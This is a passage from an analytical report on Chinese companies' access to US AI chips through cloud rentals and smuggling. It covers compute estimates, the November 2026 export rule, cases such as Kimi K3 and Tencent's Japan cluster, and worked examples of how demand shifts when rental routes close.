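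The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable in the table because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales to China in their accounts. These purchases include about 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia sold in China until BIS restricted them in October 2023, and about 1.5 million H20s. The H20s are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but to about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth, which often limits inference. China's own stock is therefore much better suited to running finished models than the table suggests, and rented chips matter most for training.

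In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated the total from the demand side, by asking how many chips China's AI industry would need for the work it does. The calculation has four steps:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendations, surveillance and other inference keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy at any moment.
2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 of them.
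3. Training needs about 128,000 more, which brings the minimum to about 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or waiting between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

Corvino and Zakaria both arrived at 2.8 million before comparing notes. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last step uses a figure of 20% that Corvino describes as contested. Corvino's range is 1.9 million, if the figure is 30%, to 5.6 million, if it is 10%.

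The last step also seems to count some idle chips twice. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, the number of working chips should be divided by it, but the 558,000 already includes idle ones. Corvino's training budget of 298 million chip-hours a year would keep about 34,000 chips busy on average. Adding the 237,000 busy with inference gives 271,000 working chips, and dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

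The demand-side method cannot measure how many chips Chinese companies rent, because a chatbot needs the same computing power whether its owner bought the chips or rented them.

### How much is in the United States?

The most recent estimate comes from a December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative founded by Konstantin Pilz. According to Rogelberg, the Center estimates that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States. ByteDance accounts for most of that. The Center expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from US cloud providers by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

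The 13% is a share of remote access, and it would be a mistake to read it as a share of all China's computing power. To get that, convert the chips into H100-equivalents and divide by ChinaTalk's total:

60,000 × 2.5 = 150,000 H100-equivalents

150,000 ÷ 2,800,000 ≈ 5%

Starting from the percentage gives nearly the same answer, since 13% of Zakaria's 1,026,000 is about 133,000, also about 5% of the total. At the low and high ends of the Center's range, ByteDance's American rentals would be 25,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1% and 18% of the total.

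ChinaTalk's total is for the spring of 2026, while the Center's figure is for the end of the year, and China has been adding chips. In Corvino's slowest growth scenario, the total reaches about 5 million by the end of 2026, and ByteDance's 150,000 would be 3% of that.

The 13% figure is only as reliable as the chip count behind it. If 60,000 Blackwells are about 13% of all rentals, the total is roughly 460,000 Blackwells, or 1.15 million H100-equivalents, of which about a million are outside the United States. If that million stays fixed, the American share would be about 2% with 10,000 Blackwells and a third with 200,000. Current evidence best supports a small American share but does not rule out a large one.

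Rogelberg also cites a SemiAnalysis projection that Chinese investment in the use of US data centres will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At the $80,000 per chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, even $20 billion would pay for 250,000 Blackwells, more than the top of the Center's range. The projection and the Center's range could both be right if much of the money is for chips that providers will deliver later, or for buildings and power. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

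A ban on US providers could cover well over 13% of Chinese rentals. The 13% excludes Oracle's cluster in Johor, Malaysia, even though Oracle is a US provider, and Zakaria calls that cluster the biggest variable in the simulation. The share that US providers supply worldwide depends largely on one contract between two companies. No one has published an estimate of that share, although it is the missing number most directly relevant to a ban.

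### AI development or TikTok?

Some of ByteDance's American rentals may be unrelated to Chinese AI development. Rogelberg points out that ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business, which needs a lot of computing power to choose videos for its users. If outside analysts see Oracle running a large cluster for TikTok, they may count it as ByteDance's.

The distinction affects whether a ban on serving Chinese companies would apply, as well as the count. If TikTok's US business rents the chips, the ban would probably not apply, because a shareholder with 19.9% is not normally a parent company. If ByteDance rents them and uses them on TikTok's behalf, the ban would apply unless it had an exemption like the one for recommender systems in the November 2026 rule.

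TikTok's American recommendations probably account for only a minor part of the Center's central estimate of 150,000, though they could account for most of its low estimate of 25,000. Corvino puts the recommendation systems of Douyin (TikTok's Chinese sister app), Taobao, Kuaishou and Pinduoduo together at the equivalent of about 30,000 H100s running at full capacity, or about 55,000 chips at 55% utilisation. TikTok's American audience is much smaller than the combined audience of those four. The comparison is loose because much recommendation work runs on other kinds of chip, as Corvino notes, and TikTok may also use its American capacity to generate or edit video.

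It is also unclear how much of the computing power rented overseas goes to frontier models. ByteDance linked the Aolani cluster partly to TikTok's AI features, and INF Tech's models were for finance and science. The number of rented chips is an upper limit on how many Chinese developers could use to build frontier models, and they actually use fewer for that.

### Are rentals growing?

In September 2026, before the November rule, SemiAnalysis projected that overseas leasing by China's largest cloud and internet companies would double between 2026 and 2029, to about 4 gigawatts (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). That implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026, compared with more than 24 gigawatts of data centres inside China.

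These leases are for data centre capacity, measured by electricity supply, rather than for chips. A rack of 72 Blackwells draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so 2 gigawatts could power about a million of them, or 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than twice Zakaria's estimate for all rentals. But leased buildings also hold ordinary servers and older chips, and tenants often take years to fill them. The projection also excludes the "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes) that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, according to Everlyn and colleagues. That figure supports the view that Western providers, including American ones, supply a substantial part of the market, though it doesn't show how powerful the chips are.

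Rogelberg attributes the same projection to SemiAnalysis's December report, so the firm had apparently not lowered it after the rule. But Nanos and colleagues write in that report that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had put related loans on hold. If that continues, overseas rentals could shrink in 2027, and the American share would rise even if ByteDance did not rent any more computing power.

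### Why no one knows the true figure

The companies that know most about how much computing power Chinese firms rent are not required to disclose it. King was not aware of any provider that shares its Chinese customers' usage with the public or the US government. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud companies what percentage of their computing power serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say. ByteDance, the largest customer, is private and files no annual report with US regulators.

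The US government had not collected the information either. In August 2026, BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, prompted the review. The identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have produced some of the data.

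Even a cooperative provider might not know how much computing power it rents to Chinese companies. A Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary in Singapore or buy from a reseller, and the provider may know only the name on the contract. Records of chip sales do not help much because they show who bought a chip but not who is using it, and the owner can rent the same cluster to a Chinese customer one month and a Japanese customer the next.

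The November 2026 rule should give BIS better information about rentals abroad, because licence applications will identify large Chinese customers. It creates no such record for rentals inside the United States, so BIS may soon know more about Chinese companies using data centres in Johor than about those using data centres in Virginia.

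## What can Chinese users do with rented chips?

A Chinese company can do almost anything with rented chips that it could do with the same chips in its own data centre. It can train a model, run it for millions of users or search satellite images for ships. It cannot put the chips in a drone, and an army would take a serious risk by putting secret data on them. The best-supported concern is that rented chips help Chinese developers train better models. The Chinese armed forces can later adopt those models, which also compete with American ones.

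### Training frontier models

Chinese companies already train leading models on rented chips, as Alibaba and ByteDance have done in Southeast Asia. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese firms train their most advanced models offshore on American chips and use Chinese chips largely for less demanding inference.

Whether a cluster is big enough for a frontier model depends partly on how long the developer can wait. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that:

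10²⁶ ÷ (989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 2.9 million days

The training run would take 2.9 million days on a single H100, or 29 days on 100,000 of them. That is about 25 times the chip time DeepSeek reported for training V3.

American developers have used clusters of very different sizes. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written before the end of 2025, Barath Harithas gives about 25,000 chips for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 100,000 for the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. Harithas expected clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 to follow. The GPT-4 chips were A100s, each about a third as powerful as an H100, so that cluster amounted to about 8,000 H100-equivalents. The known rentals compare as follows:

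| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rental below the November 2026 threshold | about 760 | more than 10 years |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | about 6,000 | 16 months |
| Tencent, Japan | about 38,000 | 11 weeks |
| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | about 90,000 | a month |
| xAI, Memphis | about 100,000 | a month |

Tan judges that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells were enough to fine-tune (adapt) an existing frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That is right about the newest models, because training one on this cluster would take 16 months, longer than any developer can wait. But the cluster had about three-quarters of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Tencent's cluster and the planned one in Malaysia are much more powerful, and either could train one of the newest models within an ordinary development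 schedule.

Harithas argues that the total number of chips in China matters less than whether one Chinese developer can gather enough of them in one place. If so, a single rental on the scale of Aolani's is more worrying than a hundred small ones. But small rentals still help developers. They run many experiments before the main training run, and these need fewer chips. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and learns from its successes. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, so a developer can spread it over several sites.

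### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, did more than any other case to change opinion in Washington. According to Stanciuc, the model scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Within days Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a system built around B300 chips. He said the company had also used other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Kratsios presented both as breaches of export rules. Importing the servers into China without a licence would have been a breach, but renting chips in Thailand was generally legal at the time.

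Kratsios had not coordinated his accusation with the Commerce Department. A few days after he made it, the enforcement arm of BIS began to review how Chinese companies reach Nvidia chips abroad. Stanciuc, citing an August Bloomberg report, writes that BIS staff were listing countries whose black markets supply China with chips and, separately, countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. The second list was unusual work for enforcement officers, because remote use was not an offence.

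The accusation is weak evidence about how much rented chips contributed to K3. Nobody has published the number of GB300s in Thailand or shown which part of the training they were used for, and Kratsios's word "likely" suggests that he was inferring their purpose. He also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Li (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* that the US government was investigating both allegations. K3's strength could have come from rented chips, smuggled chips, distillation, Moonshot's own methods or a combination of these.

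Moonshot's later dealings show more clearly that it wants rented chips. In early November it was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It also had a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the price per chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, that would cover about 1,900 chips, too few for a frontier training run but useful for experiments or serving customers.

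Financing documents seen by Bloomberg also describe a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) gives the price as about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350% above the going US rate. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner. If the documents are accurate, a Chinese developer was willing to pay more than four times the US price for the best chips.

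### Does a shortage of chips hold Chinese models back?

Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Newer estimates of the gap are smaller. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, but Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that gives the same figure for Chinese models. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7% in March.

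A small lead in score can still take months to close, so the Stanford figure does not contradict the others. The lag in months also depends on the method used to measure it. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, developers release models in jumps. An analyst will get a different lag by comparing a Chinese model with the American model just above it, comparing it with the one just below it, or fitting a smooth line to each country's releases, so a change of a month or two means little.

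A shortage of chips plausibly causes much of this lag. Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power in total, including what they rent, while Google alone owns around 5 million. Chinese executives also complain of the shortage. A vice president at Tencent's cloud business said its most severe problem in developing AI was limited chips and computing resources, according to a February letter to Senate leaders from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and three co-signatories (ARI, 2026).

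But Chinese developers were also narrowing the gap through efficiency, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in September in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*. Federal agencies blamed distillation and accused six Chinese companies of it, though analysts told Osmonbekov that it was not the only explanation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China produces itself, such as domestic chips, talent and data, from what it draws from the United States. They consider distillation especially important because it plausibly has a large effect and is relatively easy to fix. If they are right, a Chinese developer short of chips can still follow a few months behind by learning from each new American model.

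The measured lag also comes from a period when Chinese companies could rent freely, so it doesn't show how far behind they would be without rentals. A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Rented chips make up about 36% of China's computing power. In the slowest of ChinaTalk's growth scenarios, that power grows about 2.4-fold a year. If all the rentals vanished and nothing replaced them, the time needed to grow back to the same level would be:

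ln(1 ÷ 0.64) ÷ ln(2.4) ≈ 0.5 years

The same calculation for rentals in US data centres, which supply about 5% of the total, gives a delay of three weeks. These estimates measure delays in computing power. The delay in model quality could be shorter if developers saved their remaining chips for training, or longer if rented chips do most of the frontier training or for a company like ByteDance that depends heavily on rentals. A week after the November 2026 rule, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, but attributed this to a crackdown on distillation and the state of Chinese chips as well as to export controls.

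### Running models at scale

A company needs far fewer chips to run a model for the public than to train one quickly. DeepSeek reported that on one day in early 2025, it used an average of about 1,800 H800s to generate 168 billion tokens of answers. At the same rate per chip, 750 H100s, just under the November threshold, would generate about 70 billion tokens a day. If each user received 2,000 tokens a day, or about 1,500 words, those chips could serve 35 million people. Larger models and software agents that work for hours need much more computing power.

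Chinese companies have less need for rented chips to serve models at home, because their H20s have plenty of memory bandwidth. Renting helps them more abroad, where it lets them run models on reliable hardware close to users. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

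A ban on Chinese customers would not stop other companies from offering Chinese open-weight models. Once Moonshot or Alibaba publishes a model's weights, an American or Thai company can download them and offer the model from its own servers, and its customers may never deal with a Chinese company. A ban would mainly affect closed Chinese models and services that Chinese developers run themselves.

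### Military and intelligence work

At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). There is little public evidence that the Chinese military has rented American chips directly. Tan's count of at least eleven state-linked entities covers those that sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds, whether or not they got it. "State-linked" is also a broad label, because the Chinese state runs most of the country's universities and research institutes.

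China's army has good reasons to keep secret work off an American provider's machines. Cloud companies usually promise not to look at what their customers run, but they are technically able to, and US intelligence agencies can compel them to hand over foreigners' data. The provider must refuse the work if it knows that the customer is a military-intelligence body. In a crisis over Taiwan, when the army would need the machines most, the US government could have the account closed within hours.

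The Chinese army also has alternatives to renting chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that universities and research institutions probably acquire restricted Nvidia chips directly, which is one way the chips reach users in China. A few hundred smuggled chips on a closed network would suit a classified project better than thousands of rented ones.

But some military work isn't secret. A defence laboratory might rent chips to translate foreign publications, model the weather or test a method on public data. It could rent them through a civilian university or a reseller to hide its identity from the provider. A shortage of chips in China would make this more tempting.

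The indirect route is easier and probably more important. Suppose a Chinese company trains a general-purpose model on rented chips and sells it as an office assistant. A military contractor later obtains the weights and fine-tunes them on intelligence reports, using a few servers inside the army's network. A trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so two eight-chip servers can hold the model. China has legally bought about 1.5 million H20s. The American cloud provider took part only in the original training, which was commercial and did not look suspicious.

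The Chinese military's buying habits make this path likely. The ARI letter cites a review of thousands of the military's AI contracts by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that close to three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. The letter also quotes a senior US official's warning that DeepSeek "willingly provided and likely will continue to provide support" to Chinese military and intelligence operations. Screening customers for military links would miss most of these suppliers, because a company may have no such links when it rents the chips and trains the model.

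It is harder to say how much the rented chips add. The army can already download any model published anywhere, so rentals help it only if they lead to a better model than it could otherwise get. If rentals bring Chinese models forward by a few months, the army also gains a few months, provided it can put new models to use that quickly. That gain could matter in cyber operations, where a slightly better model may find flaws that its predecessor missed, but it would matter less in logistics, where the army may take years to change its procedures.

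### Surveillance

The clearest link to surveillance is iFlytek, a Chinese AI company known for speech recognition, which the United States has sanctioned over human rights abuses. According to the ARI letter, the Financial Times found that iFlytek had used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers. Such a company could use rented chips to train software that recognises voices or minority languages, then install it in police systems in China.

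Daily surveillance is less suited to rented chips. Cameras produce video continuously, and police would have to send it abroad and expose it to foreign companies. They can process it more cheaply in China, on chips well below the export thresholds. A May 2026 C4ADS investigation, cited in the group's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), studied data centres in the Uyghur region as part of the surveillance infrastructure there. A rental ban might slow improvements in surveillance software but would leave existing surveillance running.

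### Competition with American developers

The most direct effect of the rentals is commercial, since the known large customers are internet companies and AI developers. According to Tan, supporters of cloud controls say that rented chips give Chinese competitors time to catch up and then take customers from the American companies that paid for the original research. Those companies also face pressure on price; Mozilla found that Chinese open-weight models were drastically cheaper to use than American ones.

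Nvidia replies that developers who build on American chips stay tied to American technology. This argument works for Nvidia, which sells the chips whichever developer wins, but much less well for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose customers may switch to a Chinese model whatever hardware it runs on. Cheaper models also benefit the businesses that use them, including American ones. Commercial competition is the best documented of the possible harms, but it is the hardest to justify as a reason for an export control unless, like BIS, one considers keeping a technological lead a matter of national security in itself.

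### Is renting safer than selling?

Those who would rather rent chips to China than sell them emphasise what the customer never gets:

| | Chip rented abroad or in the US | Chip owned in China |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Yes | Yes |
| Resell the chip or take it apart | No | Yes |
| Build it into a weapon or battlefield system | No | Yes |
| Run secret work on a closed network | No | Yes |
| After a US cut-off | Customer keeps its models but loses the chips | Customer keeps both |

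A cut-off can work quickly. Moonshot dropped its $150 million deal in Indonesia the same week that BIS announced the November 2026 rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. By contrast, the United States has no way to recall the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have taken into China.

The main reply is that the customer keeps the most valuable product, the model weights, and nobody can recall them. Even cutting off access during training may achieve little, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. If they download each checkpoint, they can resume training on other chips and lose only a few hours of work, plus the time it takes to find the chips.

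Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses. Renting is much safer than selling if the worry is weapons, secret military computing or a lasting stock of chips in China. For training, it is safer only in that Washington can stop a developer from training its next model. That power has some value because models age quickly, so a developer that loses access to chips will soon fall behind. But Washington has to use it before the important training is finished, and outsiders may not recognise a dangerous model until months after its developer has downloaded it.

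### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

At the December hearing, Senator Katie Britt asked Huang whether a Chinese company using Nvidia chips remotely, say in Singapore, could develop meaningfully different AI capabilities from one that possessed the chips. Huang replied, "There's largely no difference," according to IANS's *Huang tells Senate there is 'largely no difference'* (2026).

Supporters of a ban regard this as a concession of their main point. If a rented chip trains the same model as a purchased one, they see little sense in forbidding the sale and allowing the rental. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, called remote access by Chinese developers "unacceptable" in his opening statement. Huang drew the opposite conclusion, saying that the earlier policy "had wisdom in it" and that changing it would have "some benefits and some dis-benefits". When Britt asked what the downside was,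 he answered that the opposite of that policy "would be decoupling", meaning a separation of the American and Chinese technology industries.

Britt asked only about the AI capabilities that a company could develop. Huang's answer is convincing on that point, and it goes against Nvidia's interest to the extent that it encourages Congress to restrict rentals. But he did not address reselling, weapons or the power to cut a customer off, where renting and selling differ greatly, so his answer does not prove that the two are equally dangerous.

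Huang's other answers also weaken the case for renting. When Senator Dave McCormick asked whether Nvidia had a system to ensure that Chinese users of clouds in Singapore or Malaysia were not on the Entity List, Huang said it did not. He told Senator Andy Kim that a chip company could hardly know users "several layers down the supply chain". Nvidia has begun to require customers to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of its chips, though Huang admitted that some will refuse. The tool can show that a chip is still in Johor, but the person using it may be in Shenzhen. Only the cloud provider can find that out, and it can cut off a dangerous customer only if it knows who the customer is.

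## Where would the demand go if only one route were closed?

Much of the demand would go to whichever route stayed open. Before the November 2026 rule restricted overseas rentals, this was a strong argument against a ban on US providers, because Chinese customers could rent the same chips from foreign-owned data centres. Now the same reasoning favours closing the American route as well. It is uncertain how many customers would move, and how many chips they would still get through a route the law had closed.

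### The older argument against a ban

If Congress had barred US providers from serving Chinese companies in early 2026, ByteDance would have lost its American clusters. But it could have rented B200s from an operator in Malaysia or Japan that had bought them lawfully, and it would have trained the same models on them. The American provider would have lost a customer, and the US government could no longer have made that provider close ByteDance's account.

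ByteDance could have moved even if there were no spare chips abroad. The American provider could have rented ByteDance's old cluster to a German company, which would then have given up the chips it was renting in Malaysia, and ByteDance could have rented those. Oil embargoes often fail in the same way, when buyers and sellers swap partners. A ban on one group of sellers reduces the buyer's supply only to the extent that swapping is slow or expensive.

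*Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), from the think tank CNAS, warned that Chinese firms might commonly turn to foreign or overseas clouds if export controls widened the gap between the chips available in China and those available elsewhere. The gap did widen, and the firms went abroad. In Johor, the electrical load of working data centres rose from 10 megawatts in 2021 to 900 in 2025, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "China's great AI migration". The article also describes a company that moved work to Malaysia with some preparation and one trip by four engineers. They flew from Beijing in March 2025 with 60 hard disks in their suitcases, carrying 80 terabytes of data for about 300 servers that the company had rented there.

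The argument's weak point was its assumption that the foreign route would stay open, when the US government could have restricted it. Tan notes that BIS already had the authority to attach conditions to chips exported to foreign data centres but had chosen not to use it. Displacement was therefore a good reason not to ban US providers alone, but it did little to justify leaving both routes open.

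### What changed in November 2026

An overseas operator now needs a licence to rent more than about 333 B200s to Chinese companies, while an operator in Virginia needs none. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to consider American ones.

Customers reacted before BIS published the rule. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad while they still could, and that one large Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in capacity. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) points out that the story relies on three unnamed sources.

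Since then the overseas market has shrunk. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already ordered. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the $80,000 per chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, that would be enough to rent about 157,000 Blackwells, or 390,000 H100-equivalents. This is more than a third of what Chinese companies probably rent overseas, though some of the money may be for buildings and power.

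These figures measure what overseas operators are losing but do not show whether their customers moved to data centres in Virginia, returned to China or found no replacement. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train their models at home and use overseas data centres for inference.

Chinese companies have reasons to avoid the United States. Tan thinks the most likely reason they preferred other countries is that the US government can collect intelligence more easily, legally and practically, inside its own borders. A customer would also have to sign a long contract knowing that Congress might outlaw it. American AI developers have already reserved much of the newest capacity.

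But the obstacles may matter less as the alternatives disappear. ByteDance already rents on a large scale in the United States. Konstantin Pilz, whose research group estimated ByteDance's rentals, told Rogelberg that US data centres appeal to Chinese companies because they offer predictable access. If Moonshot really agreed to the disputed prices in Qingyang, it might be short enough of chips to accept the risk of American surveillance too.

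A ban limited to US providers would leave another loophole. ByteDance could switch from renting chips in an American provider's data centre in Virginia to renting them in a foreign company's data centre next door. To close the American route, a restriction would have to cover every data centre on US soil.

### A worked example

Suppose a Chinese company wants 10,000 B200s. With both routes open, it rents 8,700 overseas and 1,300 in the United States, the estimated split for all Chinese rentals. Assume that a closed route still supplies 20% of what it used to, through evasion, small rentals or licences, and that the company replaces 70% of the chips it loses by renting more on the open route.

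If the United States closes only the overseas route, the company keeps 1,740 chips there and loses 6,960. It replaces 4,872 of those in American data centres, where it already had 1,300:

1,740 + 1,300 + 4,872 = 7,912

The other cases work the same way. The last two columns of the table each change one assumption. In one, the company distrusts American data centres so much that it moves only 20% of its lost overseas chips there. In the other, the overseas route leaks 60% instead of 20%.

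| | Main assumptions | Company distrusts US data centres | Overseas route leaks 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither route closed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Only US route closed | 9,688 | 9,688 | 9,688 |
| Only overseas route closed | 7,912 | 4,432 | 8,956 |
| Both closed | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,480 |
| **Extra chips denied by closing the US route second** | **5,912** | **2,432** | **3,476** |

Closing only the US route denies the company 312 chips. Closing it when the overseas route is already closed denies between 2,432 and 5,912. The percentages are invented, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern holds over a wide range of assumptions. As long as the overseas route is open, closing the US route can deny the company at most the 1,300 chips it rented there.

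The overseas route is only partly closed, because BIS can grant licences and the rule exempts recommender systems. If BIS approved most applications, Chinese customers would have little reason to switch to chips in the United States, and a ban on renting those chips would achieve little.

### How a closed route leaks

A Chinese company can hide who it is, and finding a customer's ultimate parent can be difficult. Tan's examples include anonymous shell companies, which conceal the real owner, and virtual private networks, which disguise where a user logs in from. An operator that wants the business may not investigate a Singaporean company with a plausible website very closely.

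A Chinese company can also split its demand. Thirty-one unconnected operators, each renting out just under 333 B200s without a licence, could together supply the 10,000 chips in the example. Splitting weakens the rule least for frontier training, because scattered chips suit inference and experiments better than one large training run.

There is another gap outside the five countries that have their own licence requirement for chip shipments. In Japan or Germany, for example, BIS may not examine an operator before the chips arrive, so it has to rely on the seller and the operator to recognise a Chinese customer and apply for a licence. The threat of losing future shipments would do little to deter an operator that planned to use its current cluster for five years and then close.

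Finally, a company that cannot rent chips may buy smuggled ones. This happened after the United States restricted another legal source in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Financial Times finding that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China over the next three months. When Washington lifted the restriction in July, demand on the black market appeared to fall at first. A ban on rentals could have a similar effect. Each chip that a customer bought from a smuggler instead of renting would leave the United States worse off, because nobody can switch off a smuggled chip.

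Smugglers would struggle to replace all the rentals. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they smuggled 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, while Chinese companies rent about a million. Even if smugglers kept up that pace and sent every chip to former renters, replacing the rentals would take about two years.

### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Epoch AI is 90% confident that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so it excludes cloud rentals.

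Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated both how many were diverted from their lawful owners or destinations and how many were resold in China. The two estimates should be roughly the same, because smugglers usually sell diverted chips in China.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The cases added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The model reduces this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increases it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Epoch AI's median assumption was that investigators found a quarter of all smuggling, which would make the true total four times what they found. The range was 10% to 80%. Epoch AI based these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. The median estimate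 for diversion was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

For resale, the model multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each sells per year. Journalists had found dozens of dealers, some selling a handful of chips and others thousands, so the model uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer in most periods. It then adds chips that bypass the dealers. The median estimate for resale was about 700,000, with an even wider range.

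Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging the results of many simulation runs, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because it is based on specific cases. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging such distributions raises the median.

The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but they draw on some of the same journalism, and the dealer figures largely follow an earlier CNAS estimate. ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 also started from that estimate. The diversion figures also depend heavily on two cases. Supermicro, an American server maker, accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together almost 90% of the alleged total. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, but the indictment explicitly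 says only that $510 million worth reached China.

Smaller schemes leave less evidence. For *Covert Compute*, a C4ADS report, Kondi (2026) searched trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth only $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Kondi thinks such findings almost certainly understate the problem, since they include only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

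Nanos and colleagues argue for a much larger number, with restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts having ended up in China. That much power could run about 830,000 Blackwells in Nvidia's 72-chip racks (2.1 million H100-equivalents), or about 1.2 million H100s. The claim also covers much of 2026, so it does not contradict Epoch AI's estimate, which stops at the end of 2025.

Their public evidence comes from customs statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures. The average declared price of the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones. SemiAnalysis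 puts the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

This is good evidence that expensive servers reach China through Southeast Asia. It is weaker evidence of how many are illegal, because customs codes do not separate licensed chips from restricted ones, and SemiAnalysis accepts that the gap includes ordinary servers. The firm also has private data that outsiders cannot check.

### Megaspeed

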